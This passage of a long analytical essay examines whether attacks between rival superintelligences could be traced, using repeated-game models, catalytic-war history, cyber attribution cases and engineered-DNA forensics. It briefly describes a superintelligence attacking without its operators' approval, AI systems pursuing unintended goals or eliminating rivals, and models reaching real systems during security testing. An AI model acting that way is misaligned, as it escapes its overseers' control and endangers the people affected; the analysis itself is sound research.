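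A victim that identifies its attacker by elimination may also get the right side but the wrong decision-maker. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, which Schelling admired for its detailed account of how a war might begin, an American general tries to force his country into a war with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would have known whose bombers were coming but would have been wrong to infer that Washington had sent them. A superintelligence might likewise attack without its operators' approval, or a few operators might use it without their government's approval. If A punishes B regardless of who made the decision, B has a reason to guard against its own insiders, but an insider who wants a war will not be deterred.

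The claim that only B could have done it also depends on what everyone else can do, which changes over time. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that an attack on nuclear early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but that AI will lower the level of sophistication required. A group that steals or rents B's tools may leave the same evidence as B. In the novel *On the Beach*, Egypt bombs Washington and the Americans mistakenly retaliate against Russia. There might also be a third superintelligence that neither A nor B knows about. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an AI system might begin pursuing its own goals without its designers intending it, either by accident or through its own efforts.

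Finally, A might stage an attack on itself. In September 1931 Japanese army officers, acting without authorisation from Tokyo, blew up a stretch of Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as a pretext for occupying Manchuria. If A and B were the only superintelligences, a staged attack would not fool B, which would know it had not attacked A. But it could still fool allies, or people whose permission A needed to use its weapons.

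B would then have its own attribution problem, because it could not tell whether A was lying or mistaken. If B opened its records, it might calm A if A was mistaken, but would help A plan its attack if A was lying.

### Telling two suspects apart

If a third superintelligence, C, is capable of the attack, elimination leaves A with two suspects. Economists have studied what A then needs using repeated games, models where the same parties interact repeatedly and can reward or punish each other for what the evidence suggests they did earlier. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose on it.

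Their central condition concerns every pair of parties. Nothing that one of them could do wrong may produce the same probabilities of evidence as something the other could do wrong. Economists call versions of this condition pairwise identifiability. It holds in the following example, where X and Y are two kinds of trace that A might find:

| What happened | Nothing unusual | Trace X | Trace Y |
|---|---|---|---|
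| Nobody attacked | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B attacked | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C attacked | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In the next example it fails, although A still notices 80% of attacks:

| What happened | Nothing unusual | Trace X | Trace Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B attacked | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| C attacked | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose all three agree that B pays C a fine whenever trace X turns up, and C pays B the same amount whenever trace Y does. The fine could be in computing time. If nobody attacks, the payments cancel out on average. In the first example, if B attacks, it pays the fine 60% of the time and receives it 20% of the time, so it expects to lose 40% of the fine. A fine above 25 therefore deters an attack worth 10. In the second example, B pays as often as it receives whether or not it attacks, so no fine of this kind deters it.

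A could still threaten to punish both suspects whenever it found either trace, but it would then punish them 10% of the time even if nobody ever attacked. If the punishment were a fine paid to A, the suspects' losses would not be wasted, but A would have a reason to plant the traces itself.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, works out how much is lost when the condition fails. In his example, two partners each earn 2 per round if both cooperate. One that cheats a cooperating partner earns 3, and if both cheat they earn nothing. Suppose they share a single signal, which is good 80% of the time when both cooperate and 40% of the time when one cheats. A bad signal doesn't show who cheated, so the only useful threat is to stop cooperating altogether, and they must sometimes carry it out after a bad signal that was only bad luck. If the partners always act alike, the most each can average is

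2 − (1 − 0.8)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 1.5.

If each partner has its own signal with the same odds, a partner whose signal is bad can pay the other 2.5. Cheating then gains a partner 1 but makes it 40 percentage points more likely to have to pay 2.5, which cancels the gain. The payments between the partners also cancel out, so each averages the full 2. Superintelligences might be far more patient than governments, but when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the partners, more patience doesn't raise the average above 1.5.

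An alarm that either sounds or doesn't is never enough. Suppose it sounds after 80% of B's attacks and 45% of C's, and 10% of the time when nobody attacks. If B attacks at half of its opportunities, the alarm sounds 45% of the time, the same rate as if C attacked at every opportunity. Wolitzky shows that a stricter form of the condition, called pairwise full rank, requires at least three kinds of evidence when each suspect has two options.

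Very small differences satisfy the condition in principle. If B's attacks left trace X 41% of the time and trace Y 39%, and C's left X 39% of the time and Y 41%, the fine would have to exceed 500 to deter an attack worth 10, compared with 25 in the first example, and a rival with only 100 to lose could not pay 500.

The condition must also hold for every method of attack available to a party, including imitation. If C can copy B's methods perfectly, its attack leaves trace X 60% of the time and trace Y 20% of the time. Under the agreed fines, B then pays C more often than C pays B. With a fine of 25, C gains 10 from the attack and expects a net 10 in fines from B. A punishment scheme that works well against attackers who use their own methods can therefore reward a false flag.

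Attacks are harder to trace and deter when there are more superintelligences. With three superintelligences, a victim has one pair of suspects to tell apart. With four it has three pairs, and with ten it has 36. According to *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), standard identification conditions hold for almost any evidence, whatever the number of players, so they don't capture how much more information a large group needs. In their model, cooperation fails if the information available per member is too small compared with the rate at which members discount the future. If a group relies only on collective penalties such as price wars, the patience its members need grows almost exponentially with the group's size.

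Large groups that cooperate tend to watch and punish members individually. Quebec's maple syrup federation, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers, checks each member's sales and impounds syrup from those who break its rules. A handful of superintelligences would be a far smaller group, but they might not be able to search each other's systems the way the federation can search a producer's premises. In many of these models, everyone also sees the same evidence, whereas A might be the only one able to read its own damaged logs.

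### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and is itself unchanged. As Johnson explains for the Modern War Institute, the main worry of this kind during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. The idea had reached academic journals by 1962, with *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). No catalytic nuclear war has happened.

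In 1960, Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* treated a third party's mischief, along with false alarms, as part of the problem of accidental war. He argued that neither causes war by itself, and that a bomb of unknown origin leads to war only if some government decides to attack. A government might rush that decision mainly because it sees a great advantage in striking first and expects its rival to see it too. If striking an hour earlier gains nothing, the mischief leads only to an investigation.

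Johnson thinks AI makes catalytic war more plausible because a provocateur no longer needs a bomb. The provocateur could instead feed false data to early-warning systems, flood social media with fake satellite images of moving missile launchers, or leak to one country's intelligence software a deepfake of another country's generals planning a strike. It could also attack two rivals at once and leave each believing the other was responsible, which Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack. Each victim's reaction would then seem to confirm the other's suspicions.

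His best real example did not involve AI. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. The episode shows that a forgery can easily reach a minister, though it can also be denied quickly when nobody is rushing to act.

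Johnson's war scenarios are invented, and they rely heavily on human weaknesses such as information overload, fatigue and too much trust in automated advice. A superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. But forged evidence could still mislead it, and it would be under pressure to act quickly if its rivals could disable it within minutes.

### The weaker third party

A superintelligence that lags behind its rivals has little to gain from attacking them openly. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a laggard can successfully attack a leader that chooses to defend itself only if the lag plus the time the laggard needs to prepare its attack is shorter than the time the leader needs to prepare a defence. For example, a laggard that is 15 days behind and needs 30 days to prepare its attack would fail against any leader that could prepare a defence within 45 days.

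Provoking a war between two stronger rivals may look better. Suppose C is the weaker party, a war between A and B would be worth 60 to it, and attacking A with B's methods has a 25% chance of starting one. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that A and B discover the trick and inflict a loss of 100 on C. C's expected gain of 15 exceeds its expected loss of 10, so it attacks.

C can't count on gaining from the war, because it might destroy hardware or power supplies that C also depends on. If A or B won quickly, C would face a single rival that had taken over the loser's resources. C would gain most from a long war between evenly matched opponents, but it might not be able to arrange one.

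One reply is that A and B would anticipate this. If they agreed to hesitate and consult after any suspicious attack, C's chance of starting a war might fall from one in four to one in twenty. C's expected gain would then be 3 against an expected loss of 10, so C would not attack.

The superpowers took some steps in this direction. At arms talks in Vienna in April 1970, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov called for measures against accidental launches and against war through a "provocative attack by a third party". In *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith (1970), told President Nixon that his team would give its views on the question the following week. The Americans were wary of going far, and revised their draft statement to avoid suggesting joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorised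 launches, according to a chronology published by the National Security Archive. In 1973 the two governments agreed to consult urgently if nuclear war threatened, though Henry Kissinger considered the agreement only marginally useful.

### Hesitation as cover

If A hesitates whenever C might be framing B, B can attack A and blame C. Suppose that in a given year there is a 6% chance that B attacks A and a 2% chance that C attacks A while posing as B, and that the evidence looks the same in both cases. After such an attack, A's probability that B was responsible is 6/(6 + 2) = 75%. If A retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure, it will retaliate against B. If A comes to believe that C's false-flag attacks are as common as B's real ones, that probability falls to 50% and B can attack without facing retaliation.

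A only has to think that C has become more aggressive, even if it hasn't. B would therefore benefit from spreading stories about C's skill at forgery.

A cannot solve the problem by never retaliating. C would then gain nothing by framing B and would stop, so attacks that looked like B's would again be B's. A would then be sure enough to retaliate, which would make false flags worthwhile again. If B's attack rate stayed at 6%, these incentives would balance when C's false-flag rate was about 2.6%, which would leave A exactly 70% sure that B was responsible. A would retaliate some of the time, so C could still hope to start a war, and B to escape punishment.

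Consultation helps only if an innocent B can offer A something that a guilty B cannot, since both would deny the attack. A guilty B would also gladly keep talking while it prepared its next move. Schelling suggested that each side could temporarily invite observers to see that it was not preparing to strike. Such observers could show A that B was not about to attack, which may be enough to prevent a war, but they would not show who had carried out the original attack. A guilty B could therefore escape punishment even if the consultation succeeded.

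Schelling pointed out that when two powers are on high alert, the first to stand down exposes itself to attack by the other, so they need a way to stand down together. A third party that wanted them to fight could wait until they were standing down to stage another incident.

### Which case is likely?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first powerful AI system would eliminate its rivals before they could protect themselves. It succeeds if

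attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how far the next system trails behind the first. The model assumes both systems take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so that time cancels out. If the lag averages 60 days, attack time 6 days and defence time 3 days, a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, attack time 30 days and defence time 3 days, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3%.

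Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks would be quicker to prepare than defences, which makes it more likely that only one superintelligence survives. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, although the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more. Having many developers makes several survivors more likely, because it shortens the lags between them and forces an attacker to defeat more rivals. Systems that don't know whether they are ahead also have more reason to defend themselves than to attack.

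If one system eliminates the rest, it has no rival superintelligence left to deter. A victim can most easily identify its attacker by ruling out other suspects when exactly two systems survive, but that outcome seems to require a narrow range of conditions. Short lags between developers and quick defences would let a second system survive, and often a third and a fourth. The number could also rise later as slower developers caught up, so a victim with only one suspect one year might have several the next.

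Whether attacks can be traced may affect how many superintelligences survive. In the model, the consequences of a failed attack, such as retaliation or losing access to trade, hold attackers back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an attacker with nothing to lose by failing will attack if it sees any chance of success. A leader that could hide its failed attempts would have almost nothing to lose, so it could keep trying until it succeeded.

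## How are cyber intrusions traced, and how are false trails laid?

An attacker that wants to hide a failed attempt has to hide the traces it left on its rival's machines. Investigators have decades of practice at working backwards from such traces, mostly in cases where the attackers were human. Rid and Buchanan (2014) interviewed many of these investigators for *Attributing Cyber Attacks* and concluded that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators' confidence depends on their skill, the time and sources they have, and how careful the attacker was.

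### From a compromised machine to a sponsor

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they ask what sort of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. The answers usually become less certain from the technical level to the strategic. Investigators can establish from log files how somebody entered a network, but rarely why.

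The technical work often begins with a warning sign, such as a file identical to known malware or a connection to a suspicious address. Investigators then look at the infrastructure, the servers and domain names the intruder used to send commands and collect data. Attackers reuse infrastructure and code to save money and effort, so the same server may turn up in two break-ins and connect them. A code module that anyone can download is weak evidence of who used it, but a rare one can be strong evidence. Shared rare modules tied the makers of Stuxnet to Duqu, a later spying program.

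Attackers' working hours can also help identify them. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, partly on the evidence of when they worked. The officers' systems checked for instructions during Shanghai office hours and were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Language is another clue. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in a spying program whose command servers were mostly outside Spanish-speaking countries. Both kinds of clue are easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan acknowledge, and investigators use them mainly to support a case already based on other evidence.

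The choice of targets narrows the list of suspects further. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. One spying program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Targets alone don't identify the sponsor, though, because several governments may want the same documents.

Investigators can sometimes link an intrusion to an organization by identifying one person involved. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike was tracking an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration records connected the handle to a real name, and the name led to an online photo album with a folder called "office". Details in the pictures matched a building in Shanghai that housed a signals unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this case convincing, although they report that other security companies put less trust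 in evidence about online personas. Like most of the persuasive published cases, it depended on a mistake by the intruder.

### Secret intelligence and stated doubt

Evidence from the victim's machines is limited to what the intruder did there. Intelligence officers call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its aperture, and Rid and Buchanan argue that a wide aperture matters most for the last step, identifying who ordered the operation. An intercepted telephone call between the organisers can reveal things that no amount of malicious code will. Governments also break into their rivals' networks, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists their authority and capacity to do so among the things that distinguish them from other defenders. An agency already inside the attacker's network may be able to watch an operation from the attacker's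 side.

The investigation of Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign discovered in 1998, shows how intelligence sources can help trace an intrusion. Intruders had taken material ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data from American military, research and university computers, and the FBI was at first overwhelmed. The Defense Department joined in early 1999 and added intercepted communications and human sources. Its analysts also checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Using this evidence, investigators attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence.

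It is hard to decide how much of this to publish. Detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders test it, but it can expose sources and show attackers which mistakes to avoid. Publication can also produce new evidence, because investigators can watch how the attackers react. After Kaspersky published its report on the Spanish-language program, the operators dismantled their operation within an hour. A slower shutdown might mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

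Rid and Buchanan want investigators to state their conclusions in terms of probability and to be open about what they don't know. They also warn about prejudice. If Saudi investigators found that Shia activists in Saudi Arabia had attacked the state oil company, they might assume that Iran had given the order even if nothing connected the activists to Tehran. In Bayesian terms, they would be relying on their prior to make up for missing evidence. Similarly, in February 1998 the Pentagon suspected Iraq of the three teenagers' break-ins.

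### Solar Sunrise

On 1 February intruders began breaking into unclassified American military computers. At the time, Iraq had declared three sites off limits to United Nations weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. The intruders reached at least eleven systems, including machines at air force bases across the country. They got into logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed to send forces abroad. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, and the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

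Part of the trail ran through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive, which has published FBI documents on the case, this route and the attack's timing led officials to ask whether Iraq was responsible. In a memo to all field offices, the FBI reported "major concerns" at the Defense Department about the scale and timing of the intrusions. These concerns did not amount to a finding that Iraq was behind the attack, but the suspicion reached the newspapers.

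The Emirates clue was weak evidence that Iraq was responsible. Suppose an Iraqi attack had a 90% chance of passing through Emirnet, and an attack by hobbyists who hop between servers around the world had a 15% chance. The clue would then be six times as likely if Iraq was responsible, a likelihood ratio of six. If the investigators would normally have given Iraq a 5% chance of being behind such an intrusion, the clue would raise it to 24%. If the threat of war had already led them to give Iraq a 20% chance, the clue would raise it to 60%.

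Other facts also suggested that the attacker was not a state. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* recounts that the trail also crossed Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. None of those countries became the chief suspect. The intruders used a known weakness that administrators had been told in December to fix, so the break-ins required no special skill. Hamre's description fitted how widespread the attack was better than how difficult it was to carry out.

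Investigators found the real culprits by following the connections from one computer to the next. This was slow, partly because they needed legal authority or consent to examine machines along the way, and they sought nine court orders. Harvard, whose computers the intruders had passed through, handed over records on 13 February, and the owner of another machine volunteered to preserve his logs. Meanwhile, the investigators kept the intruders busy by steering them towards already compromised systems and letting them download worthless files.

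Investigators traced the intrusions to a house in Cloverdale, California. After about three weeks, they had identified two local teenagers and an older Israeli teenager who was guiding them. By 28 February, press reports no longer treated Saddam Hussein as a suspect.

Investigators found the error because they could follow the intruders, who were still active, and because most of the computers along the way belonged to people willing to help. Rival superintelligences might have neither advantage, since an attack could be over in seconds and a rival would be unlikely to open its servers to an investigator who suspected it. The Pentagon also had three weeks to investigate. If the United States had gone to war with Iraq in the second week, the intrusions might still be remembered as an Iraqi attack.

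### The forged fingerprint at the 2018 Olympics

The attackers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, deliberately laid a false trail, whereas nobody had set out to frame Iraq in 1998. Just before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, a destructive program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer paralysed the Games' computer systems and shut down display monitors.

Security companies soon found that the attack resembled the work of several known groups. Five days after the ceremony, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported many leads but no conclusive answer. The company's analysts suspected a false flag because the resemblances were so mixed. One group of hackers might share code with another, but sharing it with several unrelated groups would be odd.

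Programs often carry a hidden record of the software tools used to build them, and in Olympic Destroyer this record looked like a much better clue than the rest. SecurityWeek reported that it exactly matched the record in components used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky found the same record in no other files in its database.

An exact match is strong evidence only if the fingerprint is unlikely to have been copied. Suppose that a North Korean attack would certainly contain this fingerprint, and that one in ten attacks by other suspects would contain a copy. Even an exact match is then only ten times more probable if North Korea was responsible than if another suspect was, which would raise a prior of 30% for North Korea to 81%. An investigator who allowed for forgery would still have thought North Korea the most likely culprit, and would have needed a way to tell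 a real fingerprint from a copied one.

Kaspersky's researchers found a false trail when they compared the record with the program. The record described a different program, and they concluded on Securelist, the company's research site, that somebody had deliberately copied the record from Lazarus's files. Another sample of the program, uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on the day of the ceremony, strengthened their case. An on-site investigation at one of the South Korean targets had also turned up inconsistencies.

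Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, said that as far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had used this kind of record for attribution before. The attackers had predicted that someone would look there, and had counted on forgery being very hard to prove. Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. That seems too gloomy, since his team had just exposed a forgery. But they exposed it because the forgers had copied one part of a program without making the rest consistent with it, and more thorough forgers would have left less to find.

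Kaspersky announced its finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. The finding removed the best evidence against North Korea but didn't show who was responsible. North Korea could still have planted a clumsy imitation of its own work, though that seems far-fetched. The British government publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Governments often know more than they announce, so 32 months is an upper limit on how long Britain needed to identify the attacker. But a threat of prompt retaliation that needed allies' support would have lapsed well before the public accusation.

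### When AI does the hacking

AI agents now do much of the work that used to reveal a hacker's habits. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They chose about thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and approved the important steps. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

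Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence. The details it did publish are consistent with a state operation, since the campaign was well resourced, the targets were of interest to spies, and the operators apparently passed their access on to other teams. None of this is specific to China, and the tools were mostly publicly available. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts objected that other security firms lacked the technical details needed to check the claim against their own data. Anthropic may have had good reasons for naming China, such as account records or information from governments, but outsiders could not check them. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims, and did not say how much of that time the attribution took.

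Since then the methods have spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attacks had become cheaper largely because of ready-made hacking frameworks, originally built for authorised security testing, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. It also said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the period to 2027, skilled hackers working with AI would make threat activity harder to identify and track.

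The skill behind an attack used to help identify the attacker, because few organisations could mount a sophisticated one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The company had seen a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state spying operation each attack many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they orchestrated their AI tools rather than by technical skill.

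### Do shared tools erase a group's habits?

Suppose a technique appears in 60% of one group's attacks and 5% of everybody else's. Finding it multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by 12. Three independent clues like this multiply the odds by 1,728, which is close to conclusive. If everyone adopts the same AI framework and the technique then appears in 50% of other attacks, each clue multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and three by about 1.7, so investigators would learn very little from the same number of clues.

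AI also lets a single group change its tools faster. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking operator whose agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Attacks are hard to link by their code when that code changes every few days.

Yet Anthropic connected this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. It did so in large part because of the targets, which included Ukrainian officials, European defence bodies and makers of military drones. AI had not disguised what the operator was after. A group can change its tools much more easily than its purpose, although other parties may share that purpose.

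The AI provider's records are a new source of evidence. Investigators can rarely tell from malicious code why somebody wrote it, but a person who directs an AI agent has to tell it what to do, often in their own language and over many sessions. In a case involving operators who probably lived in the Chinese city of Changsha, Anthropic identified two as undergraduates in computing and communications. It also knew that one of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Investigators with access only to a victim's machines would probably have learned much less.

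The evidence was still not enough to identify a sponsor. The group gathered foreign military publications and probed government networks in several regions, which looks like work for the state. But Anthropic also reported that the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, and Anthropic did not name any agency as the client. The students may have been contractors, volunteers or ambitious job applicants. Lohn notes that state hackers sometimes moonlight for criminal groups, so even a complete list of the people involved may not reveal the sponsor.

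Provider records can also incriminate the wrong party. Anthropic found criminals stealing the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI models, and noted that anything a thief does with a stolen key appears under the owner's name. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations. Anthropic still worked out that a single intruder was responsible, so the contents of the records could show that the account holders were not the attackers.

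Resellers put another layer between the provider and the user. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. One such request contained surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. That user did not own the account that sent the request and did not know that Anthropic would see it.

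An attacker that runs an open model on its own hardware avoids the AI provider, as would a superintelligence. If a state's own system attacked a rival, the most informative records would be on the attacker's servers, and the victim could read them only by breaking in or getting the owner's consent. Provider records have therefore mainly helped trace attackers who depend on someone else's AI.

Lohn considered how 48 features that scholars regard as characteristic of cyber conflict might change at different levels of AI progress. One of these features is the difficulty of attributing attacks quickly or exactly. He concluded that AI would strengthen some aspects of offence and defence, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and he called his individual assessments preliminary.

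### Two days to name North Korea

Attribution can still be fast. Thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance around 29 October 2026, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days later (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A day before the FBI's statement, the tracking firm TRM Labs had named the group the FBI blamed, known as TraderTraitor, with "high confidence" (Stone 2026, *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*).

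The thieves had to move the money through public ledgers, where anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next. They made thousands of apparently automated transactions to obscure its origin. The FBI still published a list of addresses that it said the group was using (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The list helps exchanges block the funds, but it does not by itself prove who controls the addresses.

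American investigators had also spent years studying this group's earlier thefts, so they had a good idea of what to look for and already thought North Korea a likely culprit. But they had little time in two days to look for an imitator. In this case an imitator would have had to copy North Korea's laundering methods as well as its break-in methods, and keep up the imitation while trying to hold on to the money.

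Sabotage leaves no such trail, because the saboteur has nothing to cash in. An attacker that wanted only to slow a rival's AI development could stop as soon as the damage was done. Of the cases described here, the Olympics attack is the closest to this, and it took the longest to attribute publicly.

AI has also produced intrusions that nobody ordered. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems while their developers or others were testing the models' security skills. In most cases they got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A victim could correctly trace such an intrusion to a company and still mistake it for a deliberate attack, as with the rogue general's bombers in *Red Alert*.

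## Could the source of an engineered pandemic be identified?

Unlike an intruder's software on a company's servers, a new disease may not be anyone's doing, because people regularly catch new diseases from animals. If someone was responsible, investigators would have to find out whether the organism was engineered, which laboratory made it and who ordered its release. Machine learning has made it much easier to match engineered DNA to the laboratory that designed it, but mostly in tests where that laboratory was already on a list of candidates. Scientists and governments still disagree about where COVID-19, the most closely investigated pandemic, came from.

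### Natural, accidental or deliberate?

According to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material to compare the organism with in order to trace an outbreak to nature, a laboratory or an attacker. Early samples are scarce, and doctors also need them to save lives and develop treatments. An unfamiliar organism or an unusual pattern of illness may point to an attack, but a laboratory accident could produce either.

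When a disease spreads fast, the evidence of how it started soon disappears. Suppose the total number of people infected doubles every five days, starting from one. The first ten patients make up almost a third of the 32 cases after 25 days, but only 1% of the 1,000 or so cases after 50 days. By then most of the earliest patients have recovered or died, and survivors may not remember exactly where they had been. Cleaners may have disinfected the place where the outbreak began, and traders may have sold or slaughtered any infected animals.

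The organism's genome lasts much longer, because every patient carries a copy and it changes only slowly as the disease spreads. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a model to identify which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA. It still recognised one design after simulated random mutations had changed several per cent of the DNA. Even fast-mutating viruses usually change by less than that in a year, so evidence of who designed an organism can outlast evidence of how it escaped.

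Governments can also withhold evidence. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a biological weapons plant, and killed at least 68 people, according to *my best 11,600-word guess*, an online history of biological weapons. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Western scientists were able to investigate in the city. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant in early April 1979. They published their results in 1994, fifteen years after the accident, though Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put the delay at nearly twenty years. The victims' locations were still good evidence of the source because anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, whereas a contagious disease would have made them less informative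 within weeks.

COVID-19 has no accepted origin more than six years after it appeared. The main theories are that people caught the virus from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or that it escaped during research in the same city. In a report declassified in 2023, American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin, but all judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale or information about Wuhan's laboratories.

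Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say investigators need much the same things that are missing here. They also point out that international health rules require governments to report dangerous outbreaks but include no means of enforcing this. Even with proof that the virus came from a laboratory, a government considering retaliation would still need evidence that its release was an attack rather than an accident.

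### Was the organism engineered?

Knowing that somebody engineered an organism doesn't establish that anyone released it on purpose, because laboratories engineer organisms for ordinary research and can release them by accident. Conversely, Nielsen and Voigt note that neither of the two confirmed biological attacks in the United States, in 1984 and 2001, used an engineered strain.

An American intelligence research programme called FELIX spent six years developing tools to detect genetic engineering. Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) describes how government scientists tested them on nearly 200 organisms with harmless modifications, along with unmodified ones. Early samples each contained a single organism, but by the final round some contained as many as ten, and others came from soil or the guts of cows and mice. The target was to detect 90% of engineered organisms and wrongly flag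 no more than 1% of natural ones. Individual computer models detected 55–70% of the engineered organisms. Combined, they detected about 72% and met the target for false alarms.

*Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the FELIX systems in more detail. The system ran several detection programs and called a sample engineered only if at least two found matching evidence. In a blind test on 100 samples, it detected 37 of the 60 that contained inserted DNA and raised two false alarms among the other 40. It would have raised 29 false alarms if a flag from any one program had been enough. Small edits to existing DNA were harder to distinguish from natural variation than inserted DNA was.

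These error rates matter because most outbreaks are natural. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new disease is engineered. A positive result from the combined FELIX models would raise that chance to 42%, while one from the system Adler and colleagues tested would raise it to only 11%. If investigators instead started with a 30% chance of engineering, a negative result from the combined models would still leave an 11% chance. Some engineering also leaves no detectable trace in the genome, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) explains.

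### Matching DNA to a designer

Genetic engineering attribution means using an engineered DNA sequence to work out who designed it. Genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in many ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and available materials. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature". Nielsen and Voigt compare it to the spelling, odd capitals and turns of phrase that gave away Ted Kaczynski, the American serial bomber known as the Unabomber. Few people shared all of his writing habits, although many shared each one.

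Most research on tracing engineered DNA uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Laboratories deposit plasmids with Addgene, a non-profit archive that distributes them to other researchers, so each sequence is labelled with the laboratory that supplied it. Researchers can train a model on some of these sequences and test whether it can identify which laboratories supplied the others.

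Nielsen and Voigt started with 42,364 plasmids and dropped laboratories that had deposited fewer than nine, which left 827 laboratories. They used a convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition. It scanned each sequence for patterns 12 DNA letters long and estimated the probability that each laboratory was the source. A random guess would have been right about once in 800 attempts.

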